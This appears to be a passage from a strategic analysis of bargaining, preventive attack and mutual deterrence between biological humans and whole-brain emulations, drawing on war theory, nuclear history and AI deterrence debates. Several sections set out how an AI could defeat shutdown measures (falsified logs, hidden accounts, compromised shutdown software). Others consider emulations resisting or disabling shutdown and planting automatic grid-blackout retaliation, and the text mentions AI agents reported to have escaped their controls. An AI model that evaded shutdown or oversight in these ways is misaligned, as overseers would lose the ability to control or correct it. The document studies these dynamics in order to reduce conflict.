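The example assumes that both sides care only about the average result, value the two periods equally and agree about the odds. It also assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising side takes everything it can once it is strong enough. But if emulations later gave the humans half of the 0.2 units that peace saves, the humans would have no reason to attack. Friendship, habit or a working legal system might be enough to make emulations share the savings, which gives some support to Hanson's advice to integrate the two populations.

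The last case in the table poses a problem that states do not face. A rising state can give up a province and survive, but emulations that gave up all their hardware would stop running. They could spend the first period in storage, but they would then have to trust the humans to keep a promise to restart them, which nobody could enforce either.

Unlike the usual account of preventive war, Fearon's model implies that a declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried that even if Russia never attacked, its growing army would let it support the Slavs in the Balkans more aggressively, which might break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise was not worth making because it was plainly unenforceable. Biological humans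 might likewise fear a peaceful future in which emulations set the price of electricity and outvoted them on other issues.

The humans also cannot credibly commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, because emulations would know that fighting would by then be the worse choice for the humans. If the humans could make that commitment, emulations would have to offer better terms, and the humans would have no need to attack in the first period.

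A change in power does not always lead to war, either. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational sides can usually keep bargaining if power shifts smoothly. In a ten-period version of the example, the humans' chance of winning falls from 80 to 44 per cent, and war at the start is worth 6.4 units to them. If their chance falls by four percentage points each period, the best peace is worth slightly more, about 6.47, because emulations can compensate them for each small loss before the next one. If the whole fall comes after the first period, the best peace is worth only about 4.17, so the humans go to war at the start.

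### How quickly emulations could gain power

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AI systems. These systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they can help to design better AI systems, which might speed up all further progress. He cites work by the political scientist Jack Levy on why speed matters, which is that a state in rapid decline has less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

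These reasons apply less well to emulations. Giving an emulated lawyer more chips makes her faster, up to a point, but no better at law. Emulations might eventually learn to improve their own minds, but at first they would gain power mainly by growing in number, and that number would depend on hardware that other people could count.

At present that would be a severe limit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one mind would most likely need 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent. By its estimates, all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026 and 5,000 at the end of 2027, if people used them for nothing else. With 1 per cent of the chips, emulations would number about 20 at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later. Each would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour to run, so few people would want to pay for many copies.

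But the limit is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock kept tripling each year after 2027, the limit of 5,000 emulations would rise to about 1.2 million by the end of 2032. Growth that fast may not last, and AI systems would compete for the same chips. Still, a government following the trend would see its advantage shrinking every year, much as the Germans saw their advantage over Russia shrinking.

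Anyone can see new data centres being built, which gives both sides time to adjust their bargain. Better software could increase the number of emulations much more suddenly. The number of chips an emulation needs depends largely on how much memory it takes to store the state of a brain. If engineers found a way to halve that memory, the same data centres could hold twice as many emulations, and nobody outside would notice. Such a discovery would matter far more if there were already several million emulations, rivalling the police and the army, than if there were only fifty.

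Emulations could also increase their population very quickly by copying themselves onto hardware they already owned. Suppose they owned chips that could run a million minds but rented most of them to hospitals and AI companies. They could cancel the contracts and fill the chips with copies of themselves within days. A careful government would therefore pay attention to how many emulations the hardware could run, as well as how many were already running.

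Goldstein points to research suggesting that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms if it already benefits from trade with the declining one. Emulations earning good wages from human customers might therefore be slow to use their new strength, but emulations owned by other people would have strong reason to use it as soon as they could.

### A deal over an off-switch

Power can shift between bargains, but it can also shift as a result of one. Goldstein argues that this would happen if humans and AI systems negotiated over an off-switch. An AI that agreed to have one would become weaker, so it would have to consider what the humans would demand next.

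Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and this led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds essentially the same mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power.

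Emulations might accept a remote shut-off in exchange for a guaranteed supply of electricity. Once the shut-off was in place, the government could threaten to use it unless the emulations worked for lower wages, and they would find it hard to refuse. Giving up an existing shut-off would be just as risky for the government, since it would lose its best means of enforcing whatever the emulations had promised in return.

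Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult, but hardware might make it easier than he suggests. Fearon notes that strategic territory can lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning. Conceding a master switch that stops every emulation at once would cause such a jump. If twenty data centres had separate switches, however, the two sides could negotiate over one at a time, and each could see how the other behaved before they went on to the next.

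The same is true of another of Goldstein's examples, the right of AI systems to improve themselves. He objects that permitting limited self-improvement would still allow a limited shift in power. For emulations, the nearest equivalent is the right to make copies. An agreement that allowed a few hundred copies a month would gradually make emulations stronger, but a bargain can survive a gradual shift, as the ten-period example shows. The more serious difficulty is that emulations could break the limit within hours, so they would have to convince the government that they were not about to do so.

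### Would it be safer for emulation to arrive sooner?

If the danger comes from sudden shifts, when emulation arrives may matter. Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying it would make the change more abrupt, because computers would keep improving while politicians held up the research, making the first emulations cheaper to copy and faster to run. He thought sudden transitions were more likely to cause military and social instability. He also expected delay to increase inequality, because if hardware were cheap enough from the start, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might take almost all the jobs before anyone else could compete.

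Eckersley and Sandberg's case for starting early, on slower processors, rests on much the same idea. They added, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. A larger first population might, for instance, make it harder for one clan to get far ahead of the rest. Eckersley and Sandberg do not mean that faster growth is safer.

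Although chips have become much faster since both works appeared, hardware would still be scarce if a way to emulate people arrived tomorrow, which suggests that the safe period is not over. Hanson assumed that a mind would need 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory, which about 1,600 H100s could hold. On that assumption, the world's AI chips could run roughly 26,000 emulations at the end of 2026, compared with 2,000 on the more recent estimate.

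According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is now a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. If so, chips built for other purposes will accumulate while researchers collect the data. By the late 2040s, when Schons guessed that the first human emulation might appear, there could be enough hardware for many millions of minds, and the change that followed would be about as sudden as Hanson feared.

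*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that simulations of mammal brains are now limited mainly by memory and by the speed of connections between chips. If these improve more slowly than processors, estimates based on processing power will overstate how many emulations could run.

The case for hurrying is also weaker than it looks. Spending more on emulation would probably not make it arrive much sooner, because much of the work consists of slow experiments on tissue. Delay would give people time to make computers more secure and to decide what rights emulations should have, benefits that have little place in either Hanson's argument or the one about slow processors. Slowing chip production would also reduce the risk of a sudden change, though AI companies and their governments would strongly resist it.

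An early start would not remove the temptation to strike either. The first few emulations would be almost defenceless, so a government could be certain of winning. In the two-period example, certain victory raises the value of war now from 1.28 to 1.6, and humans would need at least a 75 per cent chance of winning later to accept peace. Slow growth would keep that chance high for years. But if emulations were likely to grow from a handful to a majority within a month, a government that waited until the first one was running might wait too long. It would have the strongest reason to attack earlier, while the emulations were still a research project, and the most likely target would be a laboratory in a rival country.

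### How often states attack a rival's new technology

Governments have faced a similar choice when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that did not yet have the bomb. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Only two came without warning in peacetime: Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

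Governments have considered such attacks much more often. In the early 1960s American officials discussed using small nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a plant in South Africa in the 1970s. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s and once called off a raid at the last minute. In 1994 the American defence secretary was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but the two countries negotiated the Agreed Framework instead. That bargain collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but the United States did not attack.

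In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analysed every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear programme. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, when they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was an important predictor. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no good evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held governments back.

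That last finding is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann himself reports that India refrained from attacking Pakistan's plant partly because it feared condemnation, and that President George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor because of the likely political reaction, even though he thought the mission would be easy. American officials also thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Such fears may have little effect on average but still decide a particular case. Secret deliberations may also never become known, so nobody can say exactly how often leaders considered an attack and decided against it.

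Since 2025 the record has become less reassuring. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. Having several important facilities evidently did not protect Iran, although Fuhrmann had thought it would make an attack much less likely to succeed than the raids on Iraq and Syria, which had one each. The second round of attacks also suggests that the first did not give the attackers the security they wanted. Harvard's Belfer Center had warned that bombing can drive a nuclear programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of safety.

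Most countries that worked on nuclear weapons never suffered an attack of this kind. In Fuhrmann's survey, every country without the bomb whose facilities were attacked had an undemocratic government or was occupied by one. Nobody bombed Britain, France, India or Australia to stop their programmes. An American attack on British reactors in the 1950s would have been unthinkable, even though a British bomb also changed the balance of power. The simple bargaining model would not account for this difference because it assumes that a rising state always takes as much as it can, and the Americans did not expect Britain to do that.

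This suggests that humans would be much more likely to attack emulations if the two populations had already fought, or if a secretive group of copies controlled the emulations' hardware. Scattering the hardware would make an attack less likely to succeed, but the attacks on Iran show that it might not prevent one.

The comparison also warrants caution. A first nuclear test changes a country's position almost overnight, but emulations may become dangerous gradually, so leaders might keep putting off a decision. The raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, whereas an attack on a data centre could kill every emulation in it. That might horrify a government that regarded emulations as people, while one that regarded them as software would see only the loss of expensive computers.

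## Could mutual threats keep the peace?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other's cities, but neither did. Each government knew that retaliation would far outweigh anything it could gain by attacking. Emulations and biological humans might restrain each other in the same way if emulations could black out a country and its government could switch off their data centres. War would then be like the crash in a game of chicken, which both drivers want to avoid. But the superpowers spent years and a great deal of money making their threats reliable, and parts of what they built would be hard to copy.

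### What makes a threat work

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that many people in the West were too confident that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made a major war almost impossible. Bombers deter an attack only if enough of them would still work after a surprise attack on their bases, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The bombers must survive, receive an order to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past its defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Their owner must also be able to afford to keep them ready for years without accidents. A force that fails at any of these stages does not deter an attack, however large it is. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* adds that the system of control must survive the attack too.

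Each side must also threaten a harm that the other wants to avoid. Each has to believe that the other would retaliate if attacked, and the victim has to know who attacked. Neither side should gain much by acting quickly. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not have to act at the first alarm.

All this concerns deterrence by punishment, in which a side threatens to make an attacker suffer even if the attack succeeds. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes it from deterrence by denial, in which a side makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A government practises denial when it keeps spare transformers so that a blackout would not last long, and relies on punishment when it threatens to shut down whoever causes one. Backups are also a form of denial, since they may stop a raid from killing emulations permanently but do not hurt the raiders.

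### Could biological humans hit back?

If emulations struck first by taking over the power grid's control systems, officials would need a way of stopping them that still worked. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find the United States poorly prepared for this, though they are writing about runaway AI systems. They list six increasingly drastic responses, from monitoring a system and cancelling its passwords to shutting down the building and finally disconnecting it from the grid. An intelligent opponent could defeat most of them by falsifying the logs, using accounts that nobody knew about, or compromising the software that carries the shutdown order. No official could cut the power both quickly and lawfully, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

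Other plans for stopping AI also rely heavily on software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI runs across many computers, so unplugging one wouldn't stop it. According to DW, the kill switch that American politicians discussed in July 2026 would be technical steps for AI companies to take, rather than a physical switch. Such measures might work against a careless AI, but they would make a poor second-strike capability because an attacker would disable them first.

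Emulations would be easier to stop than the systems Colgan and colleagues worry about, some of which might move to almost any device. As long as one mind needs thousands of closely linked chips, officials will know roughly where to look. Even without a working computer, they could send people with a paper map to open the circuit breakers by hand and stop the fuel deliveries. If that failed, they could bomb the building that houses the chips. Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear in a civilisational emergency.

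This retaliation would be fairly certain but slow, because the data centre's diesel might last for days. It would deter emulations only if they doubted that they could win the war or secure another source of power before the diesel ran out.

A faster response might make the danger worse. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its AI agents escaped their controls. An automatic system could act even if an attack had cut officials off from one another. But if it protected a data centre running emulations, a false alarm could shut down thousands of people before anybody checked it. The emulations would have good reason to disable the system, and the government might mistake that for the start of an attack.

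### Could emulations hit back?

A government that struck first could stop every emulation in a data centre. Backups elsewhere might survive, but survival is only one of the requirements on Wohlstetter's list. A backup could not decide to retaliate until somebody found it a computer, started it and told it about the attack, which its memories would not include. It would then have to break into the government's systems, which would by then be on alert.

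Emulations could instead make retaliation automatic. The Hudson Institute describes one such device imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, a "Homicide Pact Machine" that would destroy the world if an enemy launched a nuclear attack on its owner. Emulations could plant software in the power grid that caused a blackout if it stopped receiving a signal from their data centre, but a broken cable might also set it off. To deter anyone, they would also have to tell the government about the software, and engineers would immediately start looking for it.

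It is also unclear whether emulations would carry out their threats. Suppose a clan lost its data centre and restarted in another country. Blacking out the attacker's cities would recover nothing, and the clan's new hosts might switch it off. A coldly calculating AI might not retaliate, but emulations who had just lost their friends might do so out of human anger, which would make their threats more believable. It is easier to see why a government would carry out a threat to cut the power, since this would shut down the attacking emulations and end the attack.

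Allies could threaten to retaliate on the emulations' behalf, but an attacker might not believe them. NATO faced the same problem. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, counts the credibility of American punishment among the alliance's main strategic questions. For deterrence to work, the Soviet Union had to believe that the United States would risk its own cities to avenge European ones. A similar promise from a country of biological humans to protect someone else's emulations would be even harder to believe.

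The emulations' most credible threat might be the loss of their labor, because nobody would have to carry it out. If they did much of the work in hospitals, banks and power companies, a government that shut them down would lose that work at once. This would deter a shutdown only as long as the government needed them running. A government that thought it could restart obedient copies from their backups would have less to lose.

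Each side would also need to know whom to punish. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. One clan of emulations could presumably imitate another. If a government answered an attack by shutting down a data centre that housed thirty clans, it might punish twenty-nine innocent ones, and clans elsewhere would learn that good behaviour did not protect them.

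### A few large sites or many scattered copies

How well deterrence worked would depend heavily on how widely emulations had spread.

| | A few large sites | Many scattered copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans' retaliation** | Slow but fairly sure, since the sites are easy to find | Partial, since some sites are abroad or unknown |
| **Emulations' retaliation** | Unlikely, since one set of raids could stop them all | Likely, since some would still be running |
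| **Knowing who attacked** | Easier, with few suspects | Harder, with many clans and countries involved |
| **Reward for striking first** | Large, especially for humans | Smaller, unless all the sites share a weakness |

Suppose a surprise attack has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and that the attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. With three sites, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27 per cent. With twenty sites it is 88 per cent, and with fifty it is over 99 per cent. If all the sites used software with the same flaw, these figures would be far too optimistic, since one attack could disable all fifty.

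In the early period, emulations would be in a position much like Austria's after the Napoleonic Wars. Jervis contrasts Austria with Britain, which was safe on its island and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread. Waiting that long would have put it in grave danger, so it claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs. Emulations with only a few sites might similarly want to watch the government's networks and influence its elections, while a government that could survive their first attack could wait.

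Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* observes that a force that could survive only a clumsy attack might suggest that its owner means to strike first. Emulations that could black out the grid but still ran in only three data centres would be in this position. Their weapon would be of little use after a well-planned raid on those data centres, so a government would reasonably suspect that they intended to use it before one.

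As emulations spread, they would become better able to deter the government, but the government would become less able to stop them. Deterrence could still work. The United States could not have killed everyone in the Soviet Union, but it did not need that ability to deter an attack. A government that could still shut down half of all emulations might be able to deter them, provided that the other half cared about the ones shut down.

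### Shulman's 90 per cent

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason why mutual threats might not keep the peace. A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related emulations willing to die for the group's shared aims. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by people who each want to go on living. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Each of the self-concerned people would therefore face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side attacked, which gives them a strong reason to refrain. The superorganisms would lose the same share of their members, but could quickly replace them with copies running on new hardware built with the spoils of war. Shulman argues that, to them, this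 would be no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day.

Deleting emulations could become routine because it would be profitable. An employer could save a rested, alert emulation, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete it and start a fresh copy for the next job. Shulman thinks this might multiply an emulation's output several times. Groups whose members agreed to it could outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations that refused might no longer earn enough to pay for the hardware they run on. He therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms unless some worldwide authority prevents it.

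Some people already hold views that would let them agree. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, rather than remaining the same individual. On this view, replacing someone with a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly over a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Others might care about their own survival but still accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

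Shulman's example becomes weaker if retaliation destroys hardware as well as minds. Copying a mind takes minutes, but chips have to be manufactured. An attacker that had lost 90 per cent of its computers would need to increase what remained tenfold to recover. Shulman mentions economies that double every few weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks. If computing power tripled each year, as the world's AI computing power did in 2025, recovery would take about two years. Either would take longer if the retaliation had also hit chip factories. Until the attacker recovered, any power that had stayed out of the war would have an advantage over it.

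If the two powers began with equal amounts of hardware, the attacker would also be worse off at first unless it captured more than 90 per cent of its victim's computers in working order. A strike that destroyed the victim would be unlikely to leave that many intact. Biological humans are an exception, because a disease could kill them and leave their computers running. But even a badly damaged superorganism might accept two years of weakness in exchange for having no rivals afterwards. The threat of retaliation against its hardware would therefore give it a reason to hesitate, but a weaker one than the threat of death gives most people.

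The example also changes if the emulations care about their own survival but have backups. Those who regard being restarted from a backup as survival might lose only the last day's memories, so they would fear death less than Shulman's self-concerned people do. But with nine-tenths of the hardware gone, most of them would have to wait in storage, and some might never be run again. Those who regard a restarted copy as somebody else would fear the attack as much as anyone does today. The philosophers' survey doesn't show which view would be common because, as Shulman notes, its question was about a person's successor, not about other copies who might continue in that person's place.

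The first emulations might lean towards the more relaxed view. If scanning destroyed the brain, a healthy volunteer would presumably have to believe that the emulation would be the same person, or at least that its existence was worth dying for. Most such volunteers would still be far from willing to be deleted every hour.

These points suggest that threats could deter most early emulations, but that those emulations would have little means of deterring anyone else. After years of growth and competition, emulations might be able to deter others but be hard to deter themselves. Biological humans would be deterrable throughout because they can't be replaced from a backup. To restrain a superorganism, a government would have to threaten something the superorganism valued more than its members, such as the saved minds it made them from, and the superorganism would probably hide those better than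 anything else.

### Limits that both sides could recognise

If deterrence failed, the two sides might still keep the war limited. Goldstein treats this as another stag hunt. If both sides limit the fighting, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better to limit the fighting if it thinks its opponent is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

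Enemies can seldom negotiate such limits during a war. Schelling argued that they rely on obvious dividing lines, known as focal points, which both can recognise without discussion. A coastline is a good one because an attack across water is unmistakable. The line between nuclear and ordinary explosives is another. It also helps if both sides can respect a limit and answer a violation in kind. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the main targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces rather than its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.

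Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AI would lack such lines. Any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. AI systems may have no cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities. Many weapons would affect the two sides differently.

Emulations share more of these landmarks. An emulated accountant remembers being a civilian, has probably heard of the Geneva Conventions and would be horrified by a massacre. Emulations could also be prisoners or hostages, and a data centre full of them would effectively be a city to its inhabitants, so a rule that spared both cities and data centres would be easy to understand.

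Peace would be harder to keep. Emulated soldiers and accountants might take turns on the same chips, and a clan could replace one with the other overnight without any visible change from outside. Borders would also offer less protection. Goldstein points out that armies usually grow weaker as they move further from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace. But distance does little to weaken a cyberattack, and an emulation can cross a border through a cable.

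The two sides differ most in which weapons can harm them. Disease and poison gas kill only biological humans. A power cut kills or suspends emulations, while most humans could live through a short one. The two sides could promise not to spread disease and not to erase backups, but neither could respond to a violation with the same kind of attack. Goldstein suggests borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed that opponents publish "price lists" for the damage they do. Such a list might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. It would assign a value to lives on both sides, and people would argue fiercely over how many copies of one person equalled a town.

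Emulation creates one possible line of its own, between stopping emulations and erasing their saved states. A government could stop emulations but keep their saved states, much as an army takes prisoners instead of shooting them. Erasing the states would be a clear and irreversible further step. The line is simple, and a government would give up little by respecting it. But suspended emulations could not check whether it was being respected, so those still running would need other people to check for them.

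### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

The closest current proposal concerns rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that a country with AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything might permanently dominate all the others. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that comes close to building such AI, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this ladder of escalation clear, keep AI projects vulnerable and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a project would be less likely to grow into what they call "mutual assured human destruction".

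Wildeford and Delaney object that nuclear deterrence worked under conditions that AI does not meet. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody knows which improvement should trigger an attack. Governments may not see what a rival's AI can do, and sabotage may fail. A state that bombed an American data centre would also risk a much larger war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because engineers can restore an earlier version and start again. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The paper notes that deterrence by denial is often considered more stable than deterrence by punishment, but delay may be too weak to stop a state that thinks its survival is at stake. States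 might then turn to punishment by threatening other targets, which would be much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, states could attack them only with missiles, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation and so needs neither a second-strike capability nor certainty about who carried out an attack. The paper also argues that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make this less chaotic.

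The reply answers the complaint about retaliation, but if every state stands ready to attack before a rival becomes too strong, a mistaken report about the rival's progress could start the fighting. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again the following year. That supports MIRI's view that sabotage delays progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He multiplies a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American breakthrough to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China then acts effectively and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down.

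By 2026 some of MAIM's critics were moving towards denial. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This advice, which draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, is nearly the opposite of keeping data centres vulnerable.

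### When the data centre holds people

MAIM would work differently if the people it was meant to deter lived in the data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025): a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one that is attacked, since it loses the project either way. But if a government threatened to destroy emulations' data centre unless they stopped making copies, they could obey and go on living. The threat would therefore be much more powerful than one against an ordinary AI project, at least for emulations who cared about their own lives.

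It would also be much more frightening. A company that fears sabotage may lose its investment, but emulations would know that any error in the government's intelligence could kill them. If the limit was unclear, they might try to disable the attackers first or move to hardware that nobody could find. Obeying would be safe only if they knew exactly what they had to do and believed the government would then leave them alone.

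The lower steps of the ladder would change too. A covert attack that corrupts an AI model wastes time and money, while a similar attack on an emulation might damage a person's memory or personality. A government that wanted to give a milder warning could reduce the power supply so that the emulations ran more slowly. They would fall behind events outside but otherwise notice little difference. This is a better first step than sabotage because the emulations would lose only time if the government later restored the power.

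Putting data centres in remote places makes sense for ordinary AI because fewer people would be harmed in an attack. But a data centre running emulations has a population of its own. A remote site would still protect biological humans, which might make a government more willing to attack it. Keeping the site deliberately vulnerable would mean holding all the emulations there hostage. The superpowers held each other's cities hostage during the Cold War, so both sides were exposed. If only emulations were exposed, humans would be free to make further demands.

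The risk to the attacker might depend on the emulations' legal status. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If the emulations in an American data centre were citizens, a foreign state that bombed it would have killed thousands of Americans and could expect severe retaliation. The response would probably be much milder if they were property.

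## Arrangements that could make both sides safer

No arrangement would remove every reason for emulations and biological humans to fear each other, but some would help much more than others. An arrangement is more likely to help if it reduces what a side would lose if the other attacked, lets each side check that the other is complying, and doesn't shift so much power that one side would refuse to agree.

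### Gestures that are hard to fake

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a peaceful side can prove it is peaceful by sending costly signals, which are gestures that a hostile side would lose too much by faking. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units equipped for crossing rivers. An army planning to invade West Germany would have needed those units much more than one planning to stay where it was.

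An expensive gesture does not necessarily show that emulations are peaceful. Suppose a government will attack emulations unless they reassure it, and that if they don't, both sides attack and each gets 1000. Peaceful emulations with the stag hunt payoffs would get 3000 from peace, so they would pay up to 2000 for it. Ambitious emulations with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs would get 5000 from a surprise attack on a government that trusted them, so they would pay up to 4000 for that trust. A gift of money would therefore not reassure the government, because the ambitious emulations would be willing to give more.

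To show peaceful intent, emulations have to make a gesture that would set back ambitious emulations more than peaceful ones, which usually means giving up something useful mainly for attack. For example, emulations that had secretly gained access to the power grid's control system could reveal how they got in and let engineers close the gap. Ambitious emulations would lose their best weapon by doing this, while peaceful ones would lose some early warning of a shutdown. Ambitious emulations might still make the gesture and settle for peace. The government would then learn little about their motives but would be safer anyway. The government would also have to make sure that the emulations had no second way in.

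A government might think there is a 20 per cent chance that emulations are ambitious, and expect 90 per cent of peaceful emulations but only 10 per cent of ambitious ones to make a certain gesture. Its estimate should then fall to about 3 per cent if the emulations make the gesture and rise to about 69 per cent if they refuse. A government should therefore avoid demanding gestures that peaceful emulations could not safely make, such as handing over their only backups, because it might mistake their refusal for ambition.

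Governments can also make gestures. A government could remove its remote shut-off but keep the circuit breakers that workers operate by hand. It could then no longer stop emulations without warning, but could still stop them within hours. Explanations may also help. Jervis recounts that when Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States. Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first in self-defence.

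### Inspection and small steps

If each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, inspection can calm immediate fears and give warning of new dangers. Jervis cautions that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. Inspection therefore helps more against preemptive attacks than preventive ones.

Biological humans could easily carry out some inspections. If one mind needs 20,000 chips that each draw 700 watts, it uses 14 megawatts before cooling, so an inspector with an electricity meter could roughly estimate how many emulations a building was running. The meter would not show what the emulations were doing, and the estimate would become too low as software improved.

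Following Schelling, Jervis also recommends splitting a large deal into small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. In the example of twenty data centres with separate shut-offs, the government removes one shut-off at each stage, and the emulations at that site let inspectors count the chips and the running minds. The government might cheat by using what the inspectors learned to plan a raid, and the emulations might cheat by locking the inspectors out once the shut-off was gone. Suppose an honest stage is worth 10 units to each side. A side that cheats gains 30 units per site instead, but the deal then ends.

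If the two sides exchanged everything at once, cheating would be worth 600 and honesty 200. If they exchanged in stages, a side that cheated at the first site would gain 30 but lose the 200 it could have earned from the whole deal. With two sites left, however, honesty is worth only 20, less than the 30 from cheating, so both sides would cheat. Each could foresee this and would do better to cheat one stage earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, so a staged deal with a known last step can fail before it begins.

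The remedy is to give both sides something to lose after the last stage. If the emulations kept selling their work and buying electricity, and this trade was worth another 50 units to each side, honesty at the final site would be worth 60 units and cheating 30. Honesty would then be the better choice at every stage. The single large exchange would still fail, because cheating would be worth 600 units and honesty only 250.

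In practice, some stages would matter more than others. After ten sites, emulations might be able to survive any raid, and the government might want to stop there. Each stage should therefore leave both sides in a position they could accept if the deal went no further. Emulations might also find the pauses between stages hard to bear, since three months would last fifteen months for minds running at five times human speed.

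### Backups held by a third party

Emulations could make themselves much less vulnerable by depositing backups with a neutral country or a foundation. To keep the custodian from running the copies as slaves, they could encrypt the files and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three together could unlock a backup. To check that the custodian still had each file, the emulations could occasionally ask for randomly chosen pieces of it.

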